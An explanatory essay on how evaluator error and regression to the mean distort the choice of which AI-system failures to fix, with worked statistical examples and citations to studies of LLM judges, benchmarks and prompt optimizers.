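# Fixing the worst-scored failures: regression to the mean and extreme evaluator error

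## How a noisy evaluator decides which failures get fixed

Developers improve an AI system largely by collecting bad outputs and changing the system to prevent similar ones. A system in regular use produces far more outputs than people can read, so an automatic evaluator usually scores them first. The evaluator may be a test script, a comparison with a reference answer, or a second language model that grades against written criteria (an "LLM judge"). The developers then work on the cases with the worst scores.

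A case can be among the worst-scored because the output was bad or because the evaluator got it wrong, so choosing the worst-scored cases selects for both. Cases chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The related winner's curse is the bias in the score of anything selected for that score. As a result, some repairs address failures that never happened, and some of the improvement after a repair would have appeared without it.

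### The repair cycle

A team typically runs the system on many inputs and scores each output. An input and its output together make up a case. The team sorts the cases by score and takes the worst k, where k is the number it has time to investigate. Choosing the cases with the highest scored severity is called worst-first selection. The team tries to work out what went wrong in each case, then changes the system. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a tool that automates diagnosis and repair, ranks the possible changes by cost. The cheapest is rewording the prompt. Next come changing the code around the model, such as its tools and preprocessing, then intervening on the model's internal signals while it runs, and finally adding training data and retraining the weights. The team scores the changed system, keeps or drops the change, and starts again.

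In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe such a cycle at the bank Nubank. One of the bank's assistants helps customers find out where their new card is. It looks up the tracking data, asks about the address and can order a replacement. LLM judges read its conversations, and each checks one point, such as whether the reply was concise. If an evaluator flags a conversation in which the assistant skipped address verification, for example, the team traces the omission to one part of the prompt, edits it and evaluates again. The team releases a new version, initially to 1% of traffic, only if its offline scores have improved or held steady.

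Nubank's judges return pass or fail, so they flag conversations without ranking them. This is still selection by score, because it amounts to taking everything above a cut-off. To check the judges, three analysts labelled conversations by majority vote. After tuning, the four judges with reported results agreed with the analysts on 73% to 89% of test conversations, up from 58% to 78%. The cycle evidently works in aggregate, since assistant versions with lower judged failure rates also had higher customer satisfaction in live tests. But this doesn't show which of the flagged conversations deserved a fix.

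### Scored severity, true severity and error

Let D, the true severity, stand for how bad an output really is by the standard the developers care about, with higher numbers worse. S, the scored severity, is the number the evaluator assigns. Evaluator error, E, is whatever separates them:

S = D + E

In an invented example on a scale from 0 to 10, the assistant is a little clumsy but correct in one conversation (D = 2), and the judge misreads the tracking data and scores it 9. In another, the assistant promises a delivery date it has no grounds for (D = 7), and the judge scores it 6. A team with time for one repair works on the clumsy conversation, where E is +7, and leaves the unfounded promise alone. If the clumsy reply was acceptable by the team's own standard, it is a false failure, meaning a case scored as a failure whose output was fine.

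On a pass/fail scale, S and D are each 0 or 1, and a false failure has E = 1. Error depends on true severity, because the evaluator can only err by being too harsh on an acceptable output or too lenient on a bad one. The textbook model, which treats E as bell-shaped noise unrelated to D, is therefore an approximation. When that model holds, the variance of S is the variance of D plus the variance of E, and the reliability, r, is the share that comes from D. An evaluator with r = 1 makes no errors that affect the ordering, and one with r = 0 sorts the cases at random. A short formula uses r to estimate how far the worst scores should fall on a second measurement.

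### Where the error comes from

Some of E changes from run to run. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), LLM judges graded the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the most self-consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. Other set-ups do much better. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports test–retest reliability above 0.9 (1 is perfect agreement) on MT-Bench for all 14 judges it tabulates.

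The same table shows that repeating the question does not remove all of a judge's error. When the experimenters swapped the order of the two answers being compared on JudgeBench, a second benchmark, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of items. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 37%, although its test–retest reliability there was 0.979, so its repeatable verdicts depend partly on which answer came first. The best judges in the table changed on about 2%, so the problem lies in particular judges rather than in the method. Averaging several scores reduces random error but not repeatable error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which averages three scores per response, therefore reports agreement with human raters as a separate figure.

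Repeatable error can also come from the material the evaluator works with, such as a wrong reference answer or an impossible task. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a check of a data-pipeline benchmark, identifies 30 columns of expected output that no reasonable reading of the task could produce. *J-tau* (2026) reports that the customer-support benchmark τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks after a round of revision.

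Tests can also be faulty. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) gives pass rates on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, before and after its maintainers revised some of them. The average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% on one task, and from 5% to between 66% and 70% on two others. Anyone reviewing those agents' worst results before the revision would have found these three tasks near the top of the list and looked for the fault in the agents instead of the tasks. Pass rates on most of the revised tasks changed far less. On one, the rate fell from 53% to 37%, because a faulty build had left the checking script without a reference and the script had been crediting wrong outputs. Reviewing the worst scores first would not catch this kind of error, because it raises scores.

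The rubric, the written criteria a judge applies, can also cause errors. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgments and that rigid ones reject good work. In its example, a grader marked 96.12 wrong because the reference answer was 96.124991…. This was one of several faults in CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. The model Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, so evaluator error accounts for only part of the increase. At Nubank, the judge that checked customer-input verification agreed with the analysts 69% of the time with its first, hand-written instructions, while a rule that always returned the more common verdict agreed 78% of the time. Tuning raised the judge's agreement to 89%, but the test set held only about 27 conversations,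 so each verdict is worth almost four points.

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs on four tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%), counting errors in both directions. The paper also introduces a competing benchmark, so its authors had some interest in finding faults, but the figure is in line with Nubank's.

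### The system varies as well

Even with a perfect evaluator, a single failure is a poor guide to what needs fixing, because the system can behave differently from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 real software issues, with automated tests as the evaluator. One agent solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. For the roughly 37% it would solve on some attempts but not all, whether a given run failed was partly luck. Setting the temperature (which controls sampling randomness) to zero did not remove the variation.

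In the terms above, this is variation in D, not E. Each run produces a new output with its own true severity, and a repair acts on the system, not on one output. Experiments can tell the two kinds of variation apart. Scoring the same output again exposes random evaluator error, while running the system again on the same input mixes that error with the system's own variation. Neither test exposes repeatable error. To find that, someone has to read the output or use an evaluator with different faults.

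When a failed task succeeds on a rerun, the success can be mistaken for a repair. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) tested generic repair methods on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems and concludes that they worked mainly by giving the system another try. It also found that complete reruns made some successful runs fail. For this reason, *DAAF* (2026), a method for choosing which component of an agent to edit, includes a rerun with no edit as a control. The verification tool in *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), an automated optimizer for coding agents, counts a task as fixed only after two passes. That helps, but an unchanged agent that solves a task half the time would still pass twice one time in four.

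### Two Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law, in its loose modern form, holds that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people steer by it. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, split it into four mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave them a more formal statement. Two of the four, regressional and extremal, need nothing more than selection. (The causal kind requires an intervention that changes how measure and goal are related, and the adversarial kind requires another party with goals of its own.)

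Regressional Goodhart is the effect already described, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise, and the chooser accepts everything with M at or above a threshold. A case that clears a high threshold probably has a high G and probably has a high error too, so G is predictably lower than M. Better measures shrink the gap, but any inexact measure has one. Garrabrant adds that when this is the only effect present, the option with the highest M still has the highest expected G, even though its M is an overestimate.

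Extremal Goodhart is less benign, because the measure's usual relation to the goal may not hold at extreme values. In Garrabrant's example, taller people are generally better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. A rule learned from ordinary cases may be too simple for extreme ones, or the process that produces the numbers may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

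Both papers consider someone who picks the highest value of something desirable. A high severity score is bad, but the reasoning doesn't depend on whether high values are good. With S as the measure, D as the goal, and the score of the k-th worst case as the threshold, worst-first selection is the same operation. But while someone who picks the best-looking option is later disappointed, someone who picks the worst-looking failures later finds them milder than they looked, which is easily mistaken for a successful repair. The counterpart of the overloaded wind gauge is a test script that crashes and records total failure whatever the output was. Anthropic assumes something similar in its advice that, with capable models, a task that fails on every one of many trials is most often a broken task.

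### Two moments of selection

Selection enters the cycle twice, when the team chooses which failures to fix and when it chooses which fix to keep. Write S, D and E for the chosen cases before a fix and S′, D′ and E′ for the same inputs after it. The apparent improvement is then

S − S′ = (D − D′) + (E − E′)

The team wants to know the first bracket but observes only the sum. Choosing the worst-scored cases tends to make E large, and keeping the lowest-scoring of several fixes tends to make E′ small, so both increase the apparent improvement. Repeatable error, however, cancels as long as the fix doesn't change the feature of the output that triggers it. A case with this kind of error stays at the top of the list through every rescoring until some change happens to satisfy the faulty check.

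The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, draws most of the failures it works on at random rather than worst-first, so it shows the choice of fixes almost separately from the choice of failures. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) reports from the system's logs that a typical edit repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6 that had passed before. The paper then simulates the process with edits whose true effects averaged zero, keeping the system's own rules for choosing which versions to build on. The median best score was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. Some of that climb is genuine, because the simulated edits differed in quality and selection found the good ones. But a rising score is evidently not enough to show that studying the failures helped.

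The usual safeguard is to hold out some cases and not use them to design a fix, choose one or decide whether to keep it. Wang and colleagues use 110 tasks to develop changes, 50 to choose among versions and 108 for the final test, and warn that scores on the 50 can overstate scores on the 108. Choosing was still worthwhile, since the chosen version matched or beat the latest one on the final test in 15 of 18 runs. Liu and colleagues settle on one candidate fix before comparing it with the unchanged system on held-out cases.

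There are roughly three views of what to do with the worst-scored cases. One is to fix the worst first, since a high score remains the best available sign of a bad output. Another is to keep that order but discount the scores for luck, and to expect part of any later improvement to be regression to the mean. The third is to distrust the most extreme scores altogether, because evaluator malfunctions are concentrated among them. The disagreement is mostly about facts, namely how many of the worst-scored failures are real, whether repairs hold when the system runs again or handles new cases, and which corrections work with the resources teams have.

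## The view that the worst-scored failures should be fixed first

People who favor fixing the worst-scored failures first can accept that some of those failures aren't real and that the scores overstate the severity of the rest. A team with time for k repairs only has to choose which k cases to take, and if it knows only their scores, the ones scored most severe are the best bet.

### Noise can leave the order intact

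Suppose that every repair takes the same effort and is equally likely to work, and that the harm a case does is proportional to its true severity. A team that can repair k cases then prevents the most expected harm by choosing the k with the highest expected true severity. If evaluator error is bell-shaped, unrelated to true severity and equally spread for every case, expected true severity rises with scored severity, so ranking cases by score gives the same order as ranking them by expected true severity.

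When true severity is bell-shaped too, expected true severity rises in a straight line with the score. A case that scores x points above average has an expected true severity r·x points above average, where r is the reliability. At a reliability of 0.5, cases that score 6, 4 and 2 points above average have expected true severities 3, 2 and 1 points above it. Correcting the scores would halve their distances from average but keep the cases in the same order, so a team would still pick the same ones.

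In this model, the selected cases are √r times as far above average in true severity as the cases a perfect evaluator would have picked. At r = 0.3, they are 55% as far above average, even though error accounts for 70% of the variance in the scores. Cases picked at random would, on average, be no more severe than the rest, so even a poor evaluator is well worth using.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* also treats the highest-scoring option as the best bet. It calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of its four effects and suggests either using a measure more tightly correlated with the goal or adding a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. With two measures, the first can guide the choice and the second can estimate the true value. For failures, this would mean ranking them with one evaluator and rescoring the chosen cases with another.

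Independent errors may be hard to get, however. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had LLM judges choose between pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Three low-cost judges from different companies all disagreed with the user in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Each comparison had only one vote, so some of the excess may come from users with unusual preferences. Even so, a second LLM judge can't be assumed to make independent errors just because it comes from another company.

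### What a missed failure costs

Repairing a false failure wastes some work, while ignoring a real one may do much more damage. Let p be the probability that a failure is real, C the cost of repairing it and L the cost of leaving it if it is real. Repair is worthwhile when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when

p > C / L

Fixing the worst-scored failures first can be worthwhile even when most of them are false. If a repair costs $500 and a real failure left alone costs $10,000, the break-even threshold is a 5% chance that the failure is real. At that threshold, a team that repairs 100 cases spends $50,000 to prevent five failures that would have cost $50,000 in total. If 30% of the failures are real, the same $50,000 prevents $300,000 of harm, even though 70 of the repairs were unnecessary.

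The 5% threshold assumes that repairs always work and do no damage. If a repair succeeds only half the time, the threshold doubles to 10%. Repairs can also do harm, as edits to the Darwin Gödel Machine typically broke almost as many tasks as they repaired. If each $500 repair also causes an average of $1,000 of breakage, the original 5% threshold rises to 15%.

Reading an output costs much less than repairing the system. Suppose a reviewer can tell for $20 whether a failure is real, and the team makes the $500 repair only if it is. Finding a real failure is worth $9,500 after subtracting the cost of the repair, so the review pays for itself if the probability that the failure is real is above about 0.2%. The cost asymmetry is therefore a very good reason to read doubtful failures, but a weaker reason to change the system without reading them.

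The threshold also doesn't rank the cases that clear it. If 400 cases clear it and the team has time for 20, the team still needs the ranking argument to choose among them.

### Ranking systems and ranking cases

Noisy scores may also seem trustworthy because they are often good enough to compare whole systems. If the errors are random and independent, the error in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so with enough cases even a rough evaluator can find the better of two systems.

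Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, tested LLM evaluators on five tasks, with 25 versions of an agent per task and 50 runs per version. (The post is from TensorZero, which sells tools for this kind of work.) On the word game Wordle, the evaluator's scores for runs of the same version had a correlation of only 0.41 with the true results. Its average scores for each version had a correlation of 0.96 with the true averages, and it picked the better of two versions 87% of the time. On the two tasks where it did worst, it picked the better version 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

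Academic work supports the general point. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) concludes that, on mathematical reasoning tasks, LLM judges are more effective and consistent when comparing models in aggregate than when judging single answers. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) concludes from theory that a judge's behaving the same way towards every system is enough to rank them when there are two score levels, but not when there are three or more.

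A pass/fail example shows how this works, and why it doesn't help with single cases. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. A system whose outputs are 80% good gets a pass rate of 78%, and one whose outputs are 60% good gets 66%. The judge ranks the systems correctly, although it understates the gap between them. But among 100 outputs from the better system, it fails 14 of the 20 bad ones and 8 of the 80 good ones, so 8 of its 22 failures are false. Scoring another thousand outputs would make the pass rate more precise but wouldn't change the proportion of failures that are false.

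Even the ranking of systems can be wrong. In Han and Kim's study of nine chatbots and 4,000 comparisons, the rank correlation between a judge's ordering and the human one (1 means the same order) ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across judges. Two judges matched the human verdict on 22 of 23 system pairs with only 25 comparisons per pair. The other three failed to settle on the human verdict for between 26% and 70% of those pairs, even with up to 100 comparisons per pair. Random noise would have averaged out, so Han and Kim attribute these failures mainly to bias. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) adds that a high rank correlation is easier to reach when the systems differ widely, so a judge that achieves one may still be unable to separate the best systems.

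A team that ranks the outputs of one system should therefore use the lower of Mishler's two Wordle correlations, 0.41. In the textbook model, reliability is the square of the correlation between scored and true severity, so a correlation of 0.41 implies a reliability of r = 0.17. Worst-first selection would still get 41% of the benefit a perfect evaluator could offer, compared with 96% under the higher figure.

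*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a similar gap when an LLM judge had to choose the best of four answers to the same prompt. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all 5,000 prompts, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer captured 21% of the possible gain over choosing at random. The scores mostly separated prompts whose answers were all good from prompts whose answers were all bad.

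This hurts worst-first selection less than it seems to, because a team sorting failures compares outputs across many inputs, where the 0.47 is closer to the relevant figure. The 0.27 matters more when the team compares outputs on the same input before and after a fix. Some inputs near the top of a worst-first list may just be hard, though, and a quick edit won't help with those. The order at the top of the list may also be meaningless. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 67% of its comparisons between answers to the same prompt were ties.

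### Optimizers that learn from failures

Automatic prompt optimizers, which rewrite a system's instructions and keep the versions that score better, are the best evidence that studying failures is useful. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced one called ProTeGi in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. ProTeGi runs the current prompt on 64 training examples and collects the ones the prompt gets wrong. It shows these to a language model in groups of four and asks for reasons the prompt could have failed. In a second request, it asks the model to rewrite the prompt to fix each problem. It then adds paraphrases of the new prompts, scores the candidates on samples of the training data and carries the best four into the next round.

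On four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to get around a chatbot's rules (jailbreaks), ProTeGi's reported gains over the starting prompt were as high as 31% and averaged 15.3%. Its average gain was only 3.9% over a search that made the same number of rewrites without looking at any errors, so much of the total improvement probably came from trying many prompts and keeping the good ones. In a larger repeat with a smaller scoring budget, ProTeGi's advantage over this search was one or two percentage points of accuracy on three tasks and five on jailbreak detection.

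Pryzant and colleagues also show how a single failure can mislead an optimizer. The starting prompt for jailbreak detection missed a message that asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project". The model concluded that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks and rewrote it to check whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task. This happened even though the label was arguably right. ProTeGi also treats every label as correct, because it only has the model look for faults in the prompt. If a correct answer were scored as a failure, the model would have to invent a fault. Test scores peaked after about three of the six rounds, which Pryzant and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting.

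GEPA, a later optimizer (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), learns from successes as well as failures. It runs the system on a small random batch of training cases, then shows a language model the steps the system took, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors or the rubric items an answer failed. The model rewrites one of the system's prompts. GEPA discards the rewrite unless it improves the average score on the same batch, and scores the rewrites it keeps on a separate validation set. To choose which version to work on next, GEPA samples among those that achieve the best score on at least one validation case, because always building on the version with the best average tends to get stuck. In a test on four tasks, this sampling roughly doubled the gain, from 6 points to 12.

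GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 45.2 to 54.9 across six tasks. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs per task, several times as many as GEPA used. GRPO did better than GEPA on competition mathematics, however. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, the strongest earlier optimizer by the authors' account, reached 58.7. All scores come from held-out cases.

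But neither optimizer starts with the worst failures. ProTeGi treats all errors in a batch as equally bad, and GEPA draws its cases at random. Most of their tasks also come with human labels or reference answers, so their scores probably contain less evaluator error than a judge's scores of open-ended conversations. The results are good evidence for learning from failures, but they provide little evidence about whether a team with a noisy evaluator should start with the worst-scored ones.

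### When some scores are noisier than others

The ranking argument depends on errors having the same spread for every case. Suppose an assistant handles long complaints, which its judge scores with a reliability of 0.3, and simple delivery questions, which the judge scores with a reliability of 0.8. Both kinds of case have the same average severity. If a complaint scores 3 points above that average, its expected true severity is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points above average. If a delivery question scores 2 points above it, its expected true severity is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points above average. Fixing the worst-scored failure first would mean fixing the complaint, which is probably the milder failure. The complaint would have to score more than 5.3 points above average for its expected severity to exceed that of the delivery question.

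The effect on a whole list can be large. Suppose half the cases are of each kind, true severity has a standard deviation of 1 point in both, and the bell-shaped model holds within each. If the team takes every case that scores at least 3 points above average, it selects about 2.7% of all cases, and 93% of those are complaints. The selected cases have an average true severity about 1.2 points above the mean. If the team picked the same number of cases by expected true severity, 93% would be delivery questions and the average would be about 1.8 points above the mean. Worst-first selection still beats picking at random, but it yields a third less benefit than selecting by expected severity and directs nearly all the team's effort to the kind of case the judge scores least accurately.

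*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes the same effect in school league tables. The equation gives the standard error of an average as σ/√n, where σ is the spread of individual scores and n is the number of scores averaged, so small schools have noisier averages than large ones. Wainer and a colleague looked at fifth-grade reading scores in 1,662 Pennsylvania schools. Six of the 50 best-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest (3%), four times as many as expected if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 worst-scoring schools were also among the 50 smallest, and across all the schools, size and scores were almost unrelated.

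People who looked only at the top of such tables concluded that small schools taught better. The Gates Foundation and others paid to split large schools into smaller ones, and Wainer estimates that more than a billion dollars was spent on the theory. The foundation moved away from the policy in 2005. A team that groups an assistant's conversations by topic and works on the topic with the worst average can make the same mistake at the bottom of its table, where topics with only a handful of conversations will be overrepresented.

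Large differences in reliability seem to be common. Scores from Mishler's evaluators correlated with the true results of individual runs at between 0.08 and 0.81, depending on the task. In the textbook model, that means reliabilities from less than 0.01 to 0.66. Each task had its own evaluator, so the figures don't measure how much one judge's reliability varies. But a team that pools scores from several judges into one list, or uses one judge for very different kinds of case, has no reason to assume that the errors have the same spread across judges or kinds of case.

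### Failures that the evaluator passed

Worst-first selection also misses every bad output that received a good score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and the evaluator fails 40 of them along with 40 acceptable ones. Half of the 80 failed outputs are then bad, compared with 10 of the 920 that passed, or about 1.1%. Someone with time for only a few cases should therefore start with the failures.

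The high cost of missed failures, which is used to defend worst-first selection, is also a reason to read some of the passes. At the invented prices above, a 1.1% chance that a pass is really a failure is too low to justify a $500 repair but well above the 0.2% needed to justify a $20 review. Reading all 920 passes would cost $18,400 and find ten failures, saving $95,000 after repair costs.

How much this matters depends on the evaluator. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that when judges accepted both of two mathematical answers, they were usually right, so such passes may include few failures. Mishler warns of evaluators that give polished outputs extra credit whether or not they are correct. The failures such an evaluator missed would mostly be confident, well-written wrong answers, which users are also less likely to notice. A change that made the assistant's wrong answers more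 polished would then shorten the list of failures without correcting any of them, and a team that read only the worst-scored cases would count that as progress.

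## The view that the worst scores are partly bad luck

A team can work through the worst-scored cases in order and still doubt the scores. The second view is that these cases are mostly worse than average but not as bad as they look, and that the difference between how bad they look and how bad they are is predictable. This matters most after a repair, because a team that credits the repair with all of the improvement in scores will keep changes that did nothing.

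### How much of a high score to believe

Let μ be the average true severity, which is also the average score if the evaluator's errors average zero. In the bell-shaped model, a case with score s has an expected true severity of

μ + r(s − μ)

The derivation relies on the fact that when two unrelated bell-shaped quantities are added, the expected value of each rises in a straight line with the total. For D, the slope of that line is the covariance of D and S divided by the variance of S. Since S is D + E and E is unrelated to D, the covariance of D and S equals the variance of D. The slope is therefore the variance of D divided by the variance of S, which is the reliability, r. An average score implies an average expected severity, which fixes the position of the line.

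Individual cases scatter around this line. If r is 0.5 and true severity has a standard deviation of 1 point, about two-thirds of cases that score 4 points above average have a true severity between 1.3 and 2.7 points above average.

Scores need a discount even when the evaluator isn't biased. An evaluator can be right on average about outputs of any given severity and still be wrong on average about outputs with a given score. Ordinary outputs are much more common than terrible ones, so there are more outputs that a harsh error could raise to a score of 9 than terrible outputs that a lenient error could lower to it.

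The estimate also depends on which average the team uses. Suppose r is 0.5 and a complaint scores 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the average for all conversations is 3, the expected severity is 6. If the average for complaints is 5, and r is the same among them, the expected severity is 7. The second estimate is better because it uses the fact that the conversation is a complaint.

### Galton's heights

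The idea of regression comes from the scientist Francis Galton, who first noticed that large seeds produced smaller ones and small seeds produced larger ones. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he then compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, and averaged the two parents' heights. On average, the children were only two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents were. Parents 3 inches above the population average had children about 2 inches above it.

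Regression to the mean needs only an imperfect correlation between two measurements, whichever came first. Galton's table of heights shows it from children to parents as well as from parents to children. A man 3 inches above average typically had parents who averaged only 1 inch above it. (The fraction is one-third, instead of the two-thirds found from parents to children, because the average of two unrelated people's heights has half the variance of one person's.) Galton thought regression happened because a child also inherits from remote ancestors, who are average as a group and dilute the parents' contribution. That can't explain the reverse effect, because children don't affect their parents' heights.

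Regression to the mean also works backwards in time for an AI system. If a team scores the same outputs twice and picks the worst from the second round, those outputs will tend to have had milder scores in the first. Comparing their first scores with their second would make the system seem to have deteriorated.

### A thousand cases scored twice

Suppose a team scores 1,000 cases, and true severity and error each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The reliability is then 0.5, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The team takes the worst 2%, the 20 cases that score about 2.9 points or more above average.

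*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* gives the standard formulas for a group selected by a cut-off. If the cut-off is z standard deviations above average, the group's average is C standard deviations above it, where

C = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and 1 − Φ(z) is the area beyond z. For the worst 2%, z is 2.05 and C is 2.42, so the selected cases score on average 2.42 × 1.41 = 3.42 points above the mean. Their expected average on a second measurement is this figure times the correlation between the two rounds. When the errors in the two rounds are independent, that correlation is r, or 0.5, so the expected second average is 1.71 points above the mean. The average true severity of the 20 cases is also 1.71 points above the mean.

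If the team changes nothing and scores the cases again, the original worst 20 will therefore seem to have improved by 1.71 points. The full set of 1,000 won't have improved. Its new worst 20 will again average about 3.42 and include only about three of the original 20.

Luck's share of the excess is 1 − r at any depth in the list, because C multiplies both the scored average and the true one and so cancels. The worst 200 cases would score 1.98 points above average and have a true severity 0.99 points above it. The single worst case would on average score 4.58 points above it and have a true severity 2.29 points above it. The overstatement grows from 0.99 to 2.29 points but remains half the excess.

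That half is a share of the excess severity, so it doesn't mean that half the cases are false failures. Almost none of the 20 selected cases would be milder than the average output. With the same scores, errors and reliability, the number of false failures depends on the true severity at which the team considers an output unacceptable. If that threshold is 1 point above average, about 16% of all outputs are bad and about 3 of the 20 are false failures. If it is 2 points above average, only 2.3% of outputs are bad and about 13 of the 20 are false failures.

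Some regression occurs with other distributions as well. *Regressive research*, an article on psychology experiments that select participants after seeing their results, points out that the problem doesn't depend on bell-shaped data. The constant share does. A more general result called Tweedie's formula, which *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes for genetic studies, assumes only that the errors are bell-shaped. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, the formula is

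expected true value = score + slope of log p at that score

where p is the distribution of all the scores. At the high end p is falling, so the slope is negative and the formula gives a discount. If the scores follow a bell curve, the slope steepens in proportion to the distance from average, and the discount remains a fixed share of the excess.

If true severity instead follows an exponential distribution, which starts at 0 and has a longer upper tail, again with a standard deviation of 1, the discount is about 1 point for all high scores. A score of 3 implies a true severity of about 2, and a score of 6 implies about 5, so the worst scores need the smallest discount in proportion to their size. If the errors have the long tail, the very highest scores can need a larger discount than r implies.

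### Regression, the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Regression to the mean involves two measurements of the same cases, whereas the winner's curse involves one measurement and the true value. Thaler (1988) credits the idea of the winner's curse to a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Suppose several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Even if their estimates are right on average, the company with the highest estimate has probably overestimated. If companies bid roughly what they think the rights are worth, the winner overpays.

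Statisticians also use the term "winner's curse" outside auctions. *SumVg*, a genetics paper, applies it to the tendency to overestimate the genetic effects that look strongest.

The optimizer's curse is the same effect when someone chooses among options by estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall is about 2.

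The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the best option then needs less luck to come first. But it shrinks more slowly than the original article reported, as Smith and Winkler (2007) showed when they corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are 1 point apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported.

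A statistics blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse affects the estimate, not the decision. A team can therefore discount the worst scores and still repair those failures first. The two views differ on how much the repairs will achieve. In the 1,000-case example, a team that took the scores at face value would expect to remove 68 points (20 × 3.42) by eliminating all the excess severity of its worst 20 cases, but even perfect repairs would remove only 34.

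The distinction between regression and the winner's curse matters in practice when some of the error is repeatable. Suppose that half the error variance in the 1,000-case example recurs every time the judge reads the same output. The correlation between two rounds of scoring is then 0.75, and the worst 20 fall from 3.42 to 2.57 on a second scoring. Their true severity is still 1.71. The team would see a fall of 0.86 and might conclude that it had removed the luck, but the new scores would still overstate the severity by the same amount. If all the error were repeatable, the scores wouldn't regress at all, but they would still overstate the severity by 1.71.

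Repeatable errors limit a common correction in health research. The review *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes* describes formulas that move a measurement towards the population average, based on the correlation between first and follow-up measurements. These formulas predict the next measurement, which is a poor estimate of the true value when a judge would repeat the same error.

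### A fixed evaluator and an improving system

Many evaluators only return pass or fail. Suppose one fails 90% of bad outputs and 5% of good ones, and that 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. It flags 90 real failures and 45 false ones, so 67% of the flagged cases are real. If the team improves the system until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are bad, the same evaluator flags 9 real failures and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of the flagged cases are real.

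| Bad outputs per 1,000 | Real failures flagged | False failures flagged | Share of flagged cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

In general, if a share b of outputs is bad, and the evaluator fails a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, the share of flagged cases that are real is

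bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

When bad outputs are rare, the false alarm rate f matters much more than the hit rate h. With 10 bad outputs in 1,000, catching all of them would raise the share of flagged outputs that are real failures only from 15% to 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% of good outputs to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

The team may also underestimate how much the system has improved. When the number of bad outputs falls tenfold, from 100 to 10, the share of outputs flagged falls only from 13.5% to about 5.9%. Even a flawless system would have 5% of its outputs flagged, and a team that mistook these for real failures would keep trying to fix the system.

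Whether the repairs are still worth making depends on the costs. At the invented prices used earlier, a 15% chance is well above the 5% break-even threshold but only just meets the 15% threshold that allows for breakage.

False failures also make it easier to mistake regression to the mean for a fix. Suppose the evaluator's errors are random and the team rescores the flagged outputs without changing anything. If 100 outputs in 1,000 are bad, 38% of the flagged ones will pass the second time. If only 10 are bad, 82% will, so a fix that does nothing would look more successful on the better system.

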